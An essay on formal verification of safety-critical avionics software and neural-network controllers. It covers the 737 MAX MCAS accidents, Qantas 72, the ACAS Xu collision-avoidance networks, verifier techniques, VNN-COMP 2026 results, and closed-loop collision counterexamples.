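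The aircraft slowed at about 1.9 m/s² between the left gear's touchdown and the end of the runway. If it had slowed at that rate from the first touchdown, nine seconds earlier, it would have needed about 2,000 m to stop, and it had 2,030 m. This rough calculation suggests that different logic might have prevented the accident, but with almost no margin.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that moves the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down. The US accident investigation agency describes the original logic in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Simplified, it was

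nose-down command ⇔ autopilot off ∧ flaps up ∧ measured angle of attack > threshold

where the threshold depends on the Mach number. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS issued another command.

MCAS took its angle-of-attack reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 21° too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the right one. The aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

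The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, traces the commands on the Lion Air flight to the false sensor reading, not to an error in the code. The software was supposed to act when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle was high, and it did. In this sense it met its requirements, and a proof that takes the sensor reading as an input would have confirmed that. The first two safety issues listed in the FAA's review of the aircraft (2021), the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands, were design decisions.

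The design relied on a safety assessment in which Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated wrongly. For normal flight, it classed this as a major failure condition, two classes below catastrophic. The class depended on assumptions about pilots, which Boeing based on FAA guidance and used for all its models. The flight recorders show how they fared:

| Assumption | What happened |
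|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the movement and can counter it with the normal controls. | On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault, the crew needed 3 minutes 40 seconds to find the answer. The crew of flight 610 never found it. |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength. | The force on the control column on flight 610 reached 103 pounds. The regulations allow 75 for short periods. |
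| Pilots immediately re-trim the aircraft to remove the force. | On flight 610, the first nose-down movement ran for 10 seconds before the captain used the trim switches. The first officer later trimmed too little. |
| Pilots follow the emergency procedure they have memorised. | The crew of flight 610 did not carry it out. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched off the electric trim, then switched it on again. |

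Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to undo each movement. Invented numbers for the pilots' response show how much depends on this expectation. One MCAS command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°, and the stabiliser could travel at most 4.2° in the nose-down direction. If the pilot trims back the full 2.5° each time, nothing accumulates. If the pilot trims back only 2°, each cycle leaves the stabiliser another 0.5° nose-down, and the fifth command brings it to its limit. If the pilot only taps the trim switches, which is enough to reset MCAS, the stabiliser reaches its limit on the second command.

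The simulator tests could not expose the problem because Boeing moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots.

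The hazard class then determined how much analysis the design received. Boeing did not have to analyse systematically which single faults could trigger a major condition. KNKT estimated a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour from one failure in roughly a million sensor hours on the MAX fleet. That rate meets the 10⁻⁵ limit for a major condition but not the 10⁻⁷ limit for a hazardous one.

One failure is very little data, but KNKT also reports 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s, mostly from sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that rate, a single sensor might almost have passed as adequate for a hazardous condition. For a catastrophic condition, a single sensor would have been unacceptable at any failure rate, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

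The investigators disagree on some points, including how Boeing evaluated a change to MCAS. An early version could move the stabiliser by only 0.6°, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests. According to KNKT, Boeing never simulated an unwanted movement of the full 2.5° at low speed. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after the change and left the hazard classification as it was.

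They also differ about the pilots. In comments on the Ethiopian-led investigation, the NTSB argued that proper crew management under existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane" (quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*). French investigators also objected to the Ethiopian report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, and both agencies published their comments separately because the report left them out.

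Even if the NTSB is right that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered, the safety assessment depended on crews responding correctly almost every time. MCAS activated on a false reading on three flights, and two of them crashed. The crew that survived had a third pilot in the cockpit, who noticed the aircraft diving. The Ethiopian accident happened after regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for this failure, though without formal training. When the NTSB issued its recommendations in 2019, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said there was a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and the experience of these crews.

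### Qantas flight 72

The Qantas incident of 7 October 2008 is harder to classify. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how a faulty air data inertial reference unit, which supplies measurements such as angle of attack to other systems, sent spikes of false angle-of-attack data to the flight control system of an Airbus A330. The aircraft pitched down abruptly, and the crew made an emergency landing at Learmonth. Fifty-three people went to hospital, twelve of them with serious injuries.

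The reference unit was faulty and sent spikes that its requirements did not call for. The flight control system then acted on them because it did not adequately check whether the data were plausible or the unit was healthy. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest this can be regarded as a system design error.

The incident supports Rushby's claim if it is seen as a flight control software failure, since the software acted on a bad reading as designed, much as in the MAX accidents. But it can also be seen as an equipment fault in the reference unit. Similar incidents on other A330s also involved these units, so an operator had reason to want them fixed whatever the flight control requirements were.

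Whether a proof about the flight control software covered the spikes would depend on its assumptions. An engineer could prove a good deal about the aircraft's pitch by assuming that the angle of attack can't jump by many degrees in a fraction of a second. That assumption is true of the air around the wing, but it was false of the data from this unit. DO-333 would require the engineer to justify the assumption, and a reviewer might then ask what happens when the unit fails.

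### How much a perfect code proof could gain

Rushby's bound on the failure rate, the probability of imperfection times the failure rate of imperfect software, gives a way to estimate what proofs are worth if requirements are the weak point. With Rushby's rough estimates, it comes to

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

The result is not an independent check on the incident record, because Rushby derived the 10⁻⁴ from a failure rate of about 10⁻⁷. The simple form of the bound is also meant for systems that act on demand, and treating hourly rates fully takes more mathematics.

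Suppose wrong requirements account for 9 × 10⁻⁵ of the 10⁻⁴ and wrong code accounts for the other 10⁻⁵. This split is illustrative, as nobody has measured it.

| | Wrong requirements | Wrong code | Bound on failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| With a perfect code proof | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| With half as many wrong requirements and no proof | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

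Removing every coding error lowers the total risk by only a tenth. To reach 10⁻⁹ with perfect code, developers would also have to make wrong requirements 90 times less likely. If coding errors instead accounted for nine-tenths of the risk, proving the code correct would remove that much, so the argument depends on how far one trusts the incident record.

The calculation also uses the same failure rate, 10⁻³, for wrong requirements and wrong code, which probably overstates the benefit of a proof. Engineers write software tests from the requirements, so the tests tend to expose code that departs from a requirement but repeat any mistake in the requirement itself. Wrong requirements that remain in service may therefore cause more failures than wrong code does.

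However, the table is based on the assumption that a proof does nothing for the requirements. In Dordowsky's helicopter study, writing the formulas exposed several flaws in the requirements, so some of the benefit of formal methods may come from that step rather than from what the proof establishes.

All the software in these cases had gone through review and testing, and none of the investigators mentions a formal proof. The record therefore shows which errors remain after those checks, and nobody has a comparable record for proved software. The lack of such a record matters less for Warsaw and the 737 MAX, because the faulty conditions are simple enough to write down, and correct code would have satisfied them even during the accidents.

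## How properties of a neural-network controller are written and proved

A reviewer who knows about crosswind landings can read the A320's one-line spoiler condition and spot the problem. A neural controller has no such condition to read, because its behaviour comes from thousands of numbers set by a training algorithm, none of which means anything to a reviewer on its own. Engineers can still write a formal property for the network and try to prove it. Researchers have tried many of the methods for doing this on one family of networks, which approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

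### The ACAS Xu networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. ACAS X is a newer design. Its developers treat an encounter between two aircraft as an optimisation problem that penalises both collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer solves the problem in advance, producing a large table that scores every possible advisory in every situation. The standards group RTCA SC-147 developed ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), ACAS Xu periodically gives the aircraft one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5° per second and a strong turn is 3° per second.

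The table takes up more than 2 GB, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, mention concern about fitting it into certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate it. Five quantities are inputs to a network:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
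- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second

The choice of network depends on two more quantities, the previous advisory and the time τ until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated. With five advisories and nine values of τ between 0 and 100 seconds, there are 45 networks.

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This last step, max(0, z), is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The final layer produces a score for each of the five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants, so all 45 contain about 600,000 numbers, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

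The networks don't copy the table exactly. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) shows two simulated encounters in which the network and the table behave differently. In one, the network alerts seven seconds earlier than the table, and in the other it turns the aircraft the opposite way. Both times, the aircraft that follows the network avoids a near mid-air collision. The examples are hand-picked, but they show that a difference from the table isn't always an error, so engineers need some other statement of what the networks should do.

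### Properties as regions of inputs and outputs

Most properties of neural networks have the form

for every input x in region X, the output N(x) lies in region Y

where N is the function that the network computes. To prove such a property, a tool called a verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If it can show that none exists, the property holds.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties of this kind for ACAS Xu. The first four are below, where s is the score for "clear of conflict". Lower scores are better, so the advisory with the highest score is the worst choice.

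| | In words | Region X | Region Y | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold. | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | s ≤ 1,500 | proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice. | as for property 1 | s is not the highest score | proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
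| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network never issues "clear of conflict". | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | s is not the lowest score | proved for 42 networks |
| 4 | The same, if the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly. | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | s is not the lowest score | proved for 42 networks |

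These are open-loop properties, which means they concern the network's output for a given input and not what the aircraft does next.

Katz and colleagues chose the properties themselves. Two of the five researchers, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had worked on the collision-avoidance system or its compression. The group wanted to show that the networks don't order unnecessary turns, don't give inconsistent alerts within a region, and don't order strong turns when vertical separation will last a long time. But they don't trace the properties to a requirements document or a safety assessment, as DO-178C would require, and they give no reason for the threshold of 1,500.

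Property 1 limits the score of "clear of conflict" but not the other four scores. If "clear of conflict" scores 1,400 and "strong left" scores 1,300, the network satisfies property 1 and still outputs a strong left turn to avoid an aircraft 17 km away.

Property 3 has a different weakness. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in 0.93 seconds at most. Even if the aircraft starts a strong turn at once, it moves only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The proof shows that the network gives an alert when an alert hardly helps, but not whether it gave one ten seconds earlier. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examines the separate question of whether the networks prevent collisions over a full encounter, and finds them unsafe.

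The four regions are also small. Property 7 covers the full range of inputs, with distances up to 60,760 feet, v_own from 100 to 1,200 and v_int from 0 to 1,200. Measured against these ranges, properties 1 and 2 apply to the top 7.9% of distances, the top 5% of own speeds and the bottom 5% of intruder speeds. Together that is

0.079 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0002

or one five-thousandth of the input space. Properties 3 and 4 add almost nothing to this. Volume is a crude measure, since some situations matter far more than others, but a network could have all four properties and behave arbitrarily almost everywhere.

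When a property failed, Katz and colleagues had to decide whether the network or the property was wrong. They accepted the 35 failures of property 2 because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. Property 8 also failed. It requires that, after a "weak left" with a large vertical separation, the network either continues with "weak left" or issues "clear of conflict". In this case the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. For both properties, the verifier produced valid counterexamples, and people who knew the system judged them.

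*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook that uses property 1 as an example, notes that writing such properties takes an expert on collision avoidance, who may still miss some cases. Its author is among those who think specification is harder than verification.

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues chose properties more systematically. For each advisory, they defined the region in which the aircraft can safely receive it, then used Reluplex to check whether the network ever issues the advisory outside that region. They trained the networks on a made-up collision-avoidance policy and found thousands of unsafe counterexamples. The properties follow from a definition of safety instead of a list of situations that somebody thought of, though the definition can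 still be wrong.

### A proof for a network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show how a proof works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y = h₂ − h₁

The property to prove is that y ≥ 0 for all allowed inputs.

The simplest method is to compute the range of each value from the ranges of the values before it. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₂. The smallest possible y is then 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2, which gives

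−1 ≤ y ≤ 2

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. An output of y = −1 requires h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. But h₁ is 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and h₂ is 0 only when both inputs are 0. No input satisfies both conditions, but the method does not account for the two neurons sharing their inputs.

Splitting the problem into two cases solves this:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂. Since the inputs aren't negative, h₂ = x₁ + x₂. Therefore y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
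- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0. Therefore y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.

Each case fixes whether each ReLU passes its value on or outputs zero, so within a case the network is a linear formula. Every input falls under one of the cases, so the property holds.

### Larger networks

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Splitting on all of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. In practice, a verifier can avoid most of the splits.

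Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It looks for a counterexample and temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined the state of all the others. Even so, property 1 took 110 hours of computing for the 41 networks on which the proof succeeded.

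Most of the leading verifiers now use bound propagation, which keeps track of how values depend on the inputs instead of storing only their ranges. In the small network, let z = x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1. On that range, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing h₁ with this line gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2 ≥ −1/2

The lower bound has improved from −1 to −1/2 without any splitting. For a deep network, the verifier carries such lines through all the layers. Graphics processors do this quickly because most of the work is matrix multiplication.

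If the bound is still too loose to prove the property, the verifier uses a method called branch and bound. It splits the problem into smaller ones, computes new bounds for each, discards those for which the bounds prove the property, and keeps splitting the rest. The verifier can split on the state of a neuron, as in the two cases above, or cut the range of an input in half. Cutting input ranges works well for ACAS Xu because its networks have only five inputs, whereas a network that processes images may have thousands.

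The choice can affect whether a proof succeeds. Dividing the small network's inputs into squares of side 0.01 and using simple ranges proves that y ≥ −0.01. This method never proves y ≥ 0, because the bound near x₁ = x₂ = 0 stays slightly below zero however small the squares are.

In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. They still count large networks and the shortage of real-world validation among the field's main problems.

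### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for thirteen tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

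The networks ranged from about 100 parameters, in an artificial network built to test the verifiers, to 138 million, in an image classifier. Many of the properties concerned robustness, meaning small changes to an input don't change the answer. Others set limits on an output, required it to rise or fall with a certain input, or required a controller to be stable.

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Property | Solved by the best tool |
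|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the ten properties from 2017 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft equipment | 60,000 to 262,000 | robustness, monotonicity, output ranges | 62 of 62 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | the system stays within its safe states | 12 of 12 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | the image shows the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
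| CIFAR-100 image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | robustness | 160 of 200 |
| Networks trained to be provably robust | not stated | robustness | 38 of 60 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and refuting 47. At least 36 of the refutations match failures that Katz and colleagues had already found, 35 for property 2 and one for property 8. The competition therefore still uses its version of property 2 to test verifiers, even though the people who wrote it decided that the networks don't need to satisfy it.

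Branch and bound accounts for much of the progress. One entrant, SuperSimple, deliberately leaves it out and uses only bound propagation and a search for counterexamples. It proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties.

The 94% doesn't mean that a verifier will succeed on 94% of the problems an engineer brings. Almost a third of the problems come from a single set that uses sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Researchers also picked many of the problems to suit the competition, some by removing easy ones and others by adjusting the size of the input region. A network's size alone is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty, because the properties of the 138-million-parameter network include some in which only one pixel may change.

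The competition also introduced a new version of VNN-LIB, its language for stating properties. The new version can express properties that involve several runs of a network, which the form "for every x in X, N(x) is in Y" cannot. For ACAS Xu, an engineer might want to require that a mirror-image encounter produces the mirror-image advisory. This requirement compares two outputs, so no single region Y can describe it. The second track included two new sets of ACAS Xu problems in the new language, but the main track still used the ten properties from 2017, even though verifiers have cut hours of computing to less than two minutes.

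### Checking a proof without trusting the verifier

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on that input. But when a verifier reports that a property holds, there is usually nothing to check except the verifier's own code, which may contain bugs.

In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, and Agate gave 955. Many of the incorrect answers were probably not false proofs, because the count includes missing counterexamples, and Agate's developer blames a bug in the code that writes counterexamples out. However, the count can also miss false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and rely on another tool to find a counterexample. Two of the problem sets address this, one by using problems with known answers and the other by planting counterexamples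 that are hard to find.

The tool in second place, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers found no incorrect results. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so an assessor who wanted to rely on it for an aircraft would have to ask whether anyone understands its code well enough to vouch for it.

A verifier can avoid the question by writing out its proof in a form that a separate program can check. For the small network, the proof would show that a counterexample, with y < 0, is impossible in each of two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = 2x₂, so x₂ would have to be negative, which is outside the allowed range. If x₁ < x₂, then y = x₁ + x₂, so at least one input would have to be negative, which is again outside the range.

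For a larger network, the proof has many more cases. In each case, the verifier supplies multipliers for the inequalities so that they add up to a contradiction such as 0 < 0. Finding these multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover all inputs.

Researchers have extended Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to output proofs of its results. They have also written a checker for these proofs in the theorem prover Imandra, which lets them prove that the checker itself is correct. A proof that passes is machine-checked, meaning that a program has verified every step. Most users don't get machine-checked proofs yet, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them from competitors as a longer-term goal.

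A checked proof removes some reasons for doubt but not others:

| Possible mistake | Does a checked proof rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The verifier overlooked a case. | yes |
| Rounding errors in the verifier led to a wrong conclusion. | yes, if the checker uses exact fractions |
| The checker has a bug. | only if someone has proved the checker correct, and then the theorem prover needs to be right |
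| The network on the aircraft differs from the one in the proof. | no |
| An engineer entered an angle in degrees instead of radians. | no |
| The aircraft's computer rounds numbers differently from the proof. | no |
| The property permits dangerous behaviour. | no |

Ladner and colleagues explain that the old version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so every team wrote its own program to read properties, and the tools accepted slightly different input. The new version has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

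### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs about neural networks assume exact real-number arithmetic, while the aircraft's computer uses floating-point numbers and rounds after every operation. As with conventional software, a proved property can therefore fail to hold for the program that runs on the aircraft.

The small network has the property that y is greater than 0 whenever x₂ is greater than 0, because y is 2x₂ in one case and x₁ + x₂ in the other. Let x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10⁻⁹. In real arithmetic, y is 2 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, both 1 + 10⁻⁹ and 1 − 10⁻⁹ round to 1, so the program computes h₁ = h₂ = 1 and y = 0, which violates the property even though the proof is correct.

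Rounding inside the verifier is a separate problem. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness. A checker with exact arithmetic would fix this, but not rounding on the aircraft.

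The VNN-COMP 2026 organisers had to deal with both kinds of rounding. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could get credit for refuting a property that another had correctly proved. They now require the input to lie exactly within the region, and they run the network in one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the result to declare another tool's proof wrong. They acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases can depend on the software and the order of its calculations.

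Avionics developers can't settle the matter with a scoring rule, because DO-333 requires those who want credit for a proof about source code to show that the property still holds for the executable. For a network, that would have to include the effects of rounding. Urban and Miné likewise conclude from Airbus's choice of tools that verifiers for safety-critical software should be sound for floating-point computations. The developers of PyRAT, one of the competition's entrants, say that it is sound for such computations, at least when it runs on an ordinary processor.

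Another solution is to prove a stronger property. Suppose a verifier proves that the score of "strong right" is always at least 0.01 below the other four, and a separate analysis shows that rounding changes each score by at most 0.0001. Rounding can reduce the difference by at most 0.0002, so the aircraft's computer also selects "strong right".

This problem differs from the specification gap. The network in the proof and the program on the aircraft are both exact mathematical objects, so engineers can calculate how far apart their outputs can be. They have no similar way to calculate the distance between property 1 and what the people responsible for safety want. The consequences also differ. If rounding raises the score of "clear of conflict" from 1,500 to 1,500.0001, the program violates property 1, but this has no practical effect unless another advisory has almost the same score. But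 a network can satisfy property 1 without any rounding error and still order a strong turn for no reason.

### A Boeing network that did not turn away

The ACAS Xu networks were trained to imitate a table. Boeing trained another collision-avoidance network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards for good results. No table or earlier program defines the right answer for such a network, so engineers have to derive its properties from what they want the aircraft to do.

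Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Boeing, had already used a verifier called Venus on two Boeing networks. They looked for conditions under which the networks were safe, and for counterexamples where they weren't.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises a later analysis that Cofer, of the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, carried out with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev. They wanted to know whether the network could take two aircraft from a safe distance to an unsafe one. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, but the distance between two aircraft involves squares, so the team first had to rewrite the property in linear form. They then examined particular kinds of encounter, including overtaking and meeting head-on.

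When both aircraft flew in the same direction and were less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away from the intruder, as the team expected. But when an approaching intruder had reached the minimum separation distance, the network did not always turn away, which Cofer lists as unintended behaviour.

The team stated what the aircraft should do, and the verifier found inputs for which the network did something else, so nobody had to suspect this fault in advance. Testing would have found it only if someone had happened to try one of those inputs. But if the team had checked only aircraft flying in the same direction, and not approaching aircraft, they would have had a valid proof and no sign of the problem.

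## From properties of the network to the safety of the flight

A network can satisfy a property that engineers wrote for safety reasons and still steer the aircraft into a collision. For example, Property 3 of the ACAS Xu networks rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching, but it does not rule out advising a turn in the wrong direction.

### A network that always turns left

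If all of a network's weights are zero, its output is the same for every input. Suppose the constants in its last layer give "strong left" a score of 0, "clear of conflict" a score of 1 and the other three advisories a score of 2. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the network advises a strong left turn in every situation. Any verifier would immediately prove that this network has property 3.

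With an intruder added to the example, the aircraft with the network flies due north and the intruder flies due south, both at 1,000 feet per second and at the same altitude. The intruder starts 19,550 feet ahead and 2,560 feet to the left. If neither aircraft turns, they pass 2,560 feet apart, about five times the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. But if the aircraft with the network makes a strong left turn of 3° per second, after ten seconds it is 9,550 feet north and 2,560 feet west of where it started, and the intruder is at the same point.

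Property 3 never applies during this encounter, because the aircraft are no longer head-on when they get close. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale where the property does apply. Suppose the intruder is 1,800 feet away and 21 feet to the left of the aircraft's track. The two meet in 0.9 seconds, and by then the turn has moved the aircraft 21 feet to the left. Two small unmanned aircraft that would have narrowly missed each other now collide.

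If the aircraft are at the same altitude, property 3 covers only situations in which it is already too late for any advisory to prevent a near mid-air collision.

The always-left network has half of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote:

| Property | ACAS Xu networks in 2017 | Always-left network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold | proved for 41, undecided for 4 | holds |
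| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | proved for 1, refuted for 35 | holds |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | holds |
| 4. Intruder close ahead and slower: not "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | holds |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved for 1 | fails |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | fails |
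| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | undecided for 1 | fails |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | refuted for 1 | fails |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | proved for 1 | holds |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | fails |

The always-left network even has property 2, which 35 of the real networks lack. It fails five other properties, but Katz and colleagues checked each of those on a single network, and those checks covered only four of the 45 networks. An engineer could replace the other 41 with the always-left network, and every property that Katz and colleagues checked on them would hold.

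### Working backwards from a collision

None of the ten properties covers collisions, although the system exists to prevent them. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran tried to prove that if two aircraft start out of range of each other and one follows the networks' advisories, they never come within 500 feet at the same altitude. This is a closed-loop property, meaning it concerns the whole flight, in which the controller, the aircraft and its surroundings affect one another over time. Every turn changes the network's next input, and the system can issue a new advisory each second.

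Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The aircraft with the networks also keeps a constant speed, and it adjusts its heading once a second.
- It turns at exactly the advised rate, and flies straight on "clear of conflict".
- Its sensors make no errors.
- It follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

A proof that relies on assumptions such as accurate sensors and prompt pilots does not cover flights where those assumptions are false. But a counterexample found under the same assumptions is more convincing, because a noisy sensor or a slow pilot cannot have caused the collision.

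Tracing all possible flights forwards would mean starting from an enormous number of situations. Bak and Tran started from the collisions and worked backwards:

1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small sets, each with a narrow range of positions, headings and speeds and one last advisory.
2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier, given that advisory.
3. Run the networks on those earlier situations, and keep only the ones where they would have issued that advisory.
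4. Repeat until nothing is left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

If nothing is left, no flight leads to that set of collisions. If the search gets beyond the system's range, it has found a flight that begins safely and ends in a collision.

Step 3 is hard because each set contains infinitely many situations. Bak and Tran therefore changed the controller slightly, so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before it runs a network. Running the network once then gives the advisory for every situation in a grid cell. The method needs no verifier and works for networks of any size or type. However, the resulting proof applies only to the rounded system. When the search finds a collision, Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks, and if no collision occurs, they make the grid finer and search again.

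The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5°. That gave 4 position cells, 11 ranges for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion, or 1,267,200 sets in all. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. The original networks also led to collisions.

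### Four collisions

| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the aircraft still came within 309 feet of each other. |
| 114 | 1,100 | The intruder was overtaking and would have passed well clear. The system turned the aircraft into its path, and they came within 254 feet. |
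| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft started at different altitudes. The system ordered right turns until they were at the same altitude and just under 500 feet apart. |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, at the end of a 159-second flight. |

Bak and Tran find the second case particularly concerning. Based on the starting positions and speeds they report, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. The system issued "clear of conflict" for seven seconds and then only weak or strong right turns for the remaining 54. The real networks therefore behaved much like the always-left network, but with right turns instead of left.

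None of the ten properties applies at any point in that flight. Those for the networks that handle aircraft at the same altitude apply only to a much faster aircraft or to an intruder flying in almost the opposite direction. The collision would have been possible even if all ten properties had held for every network.

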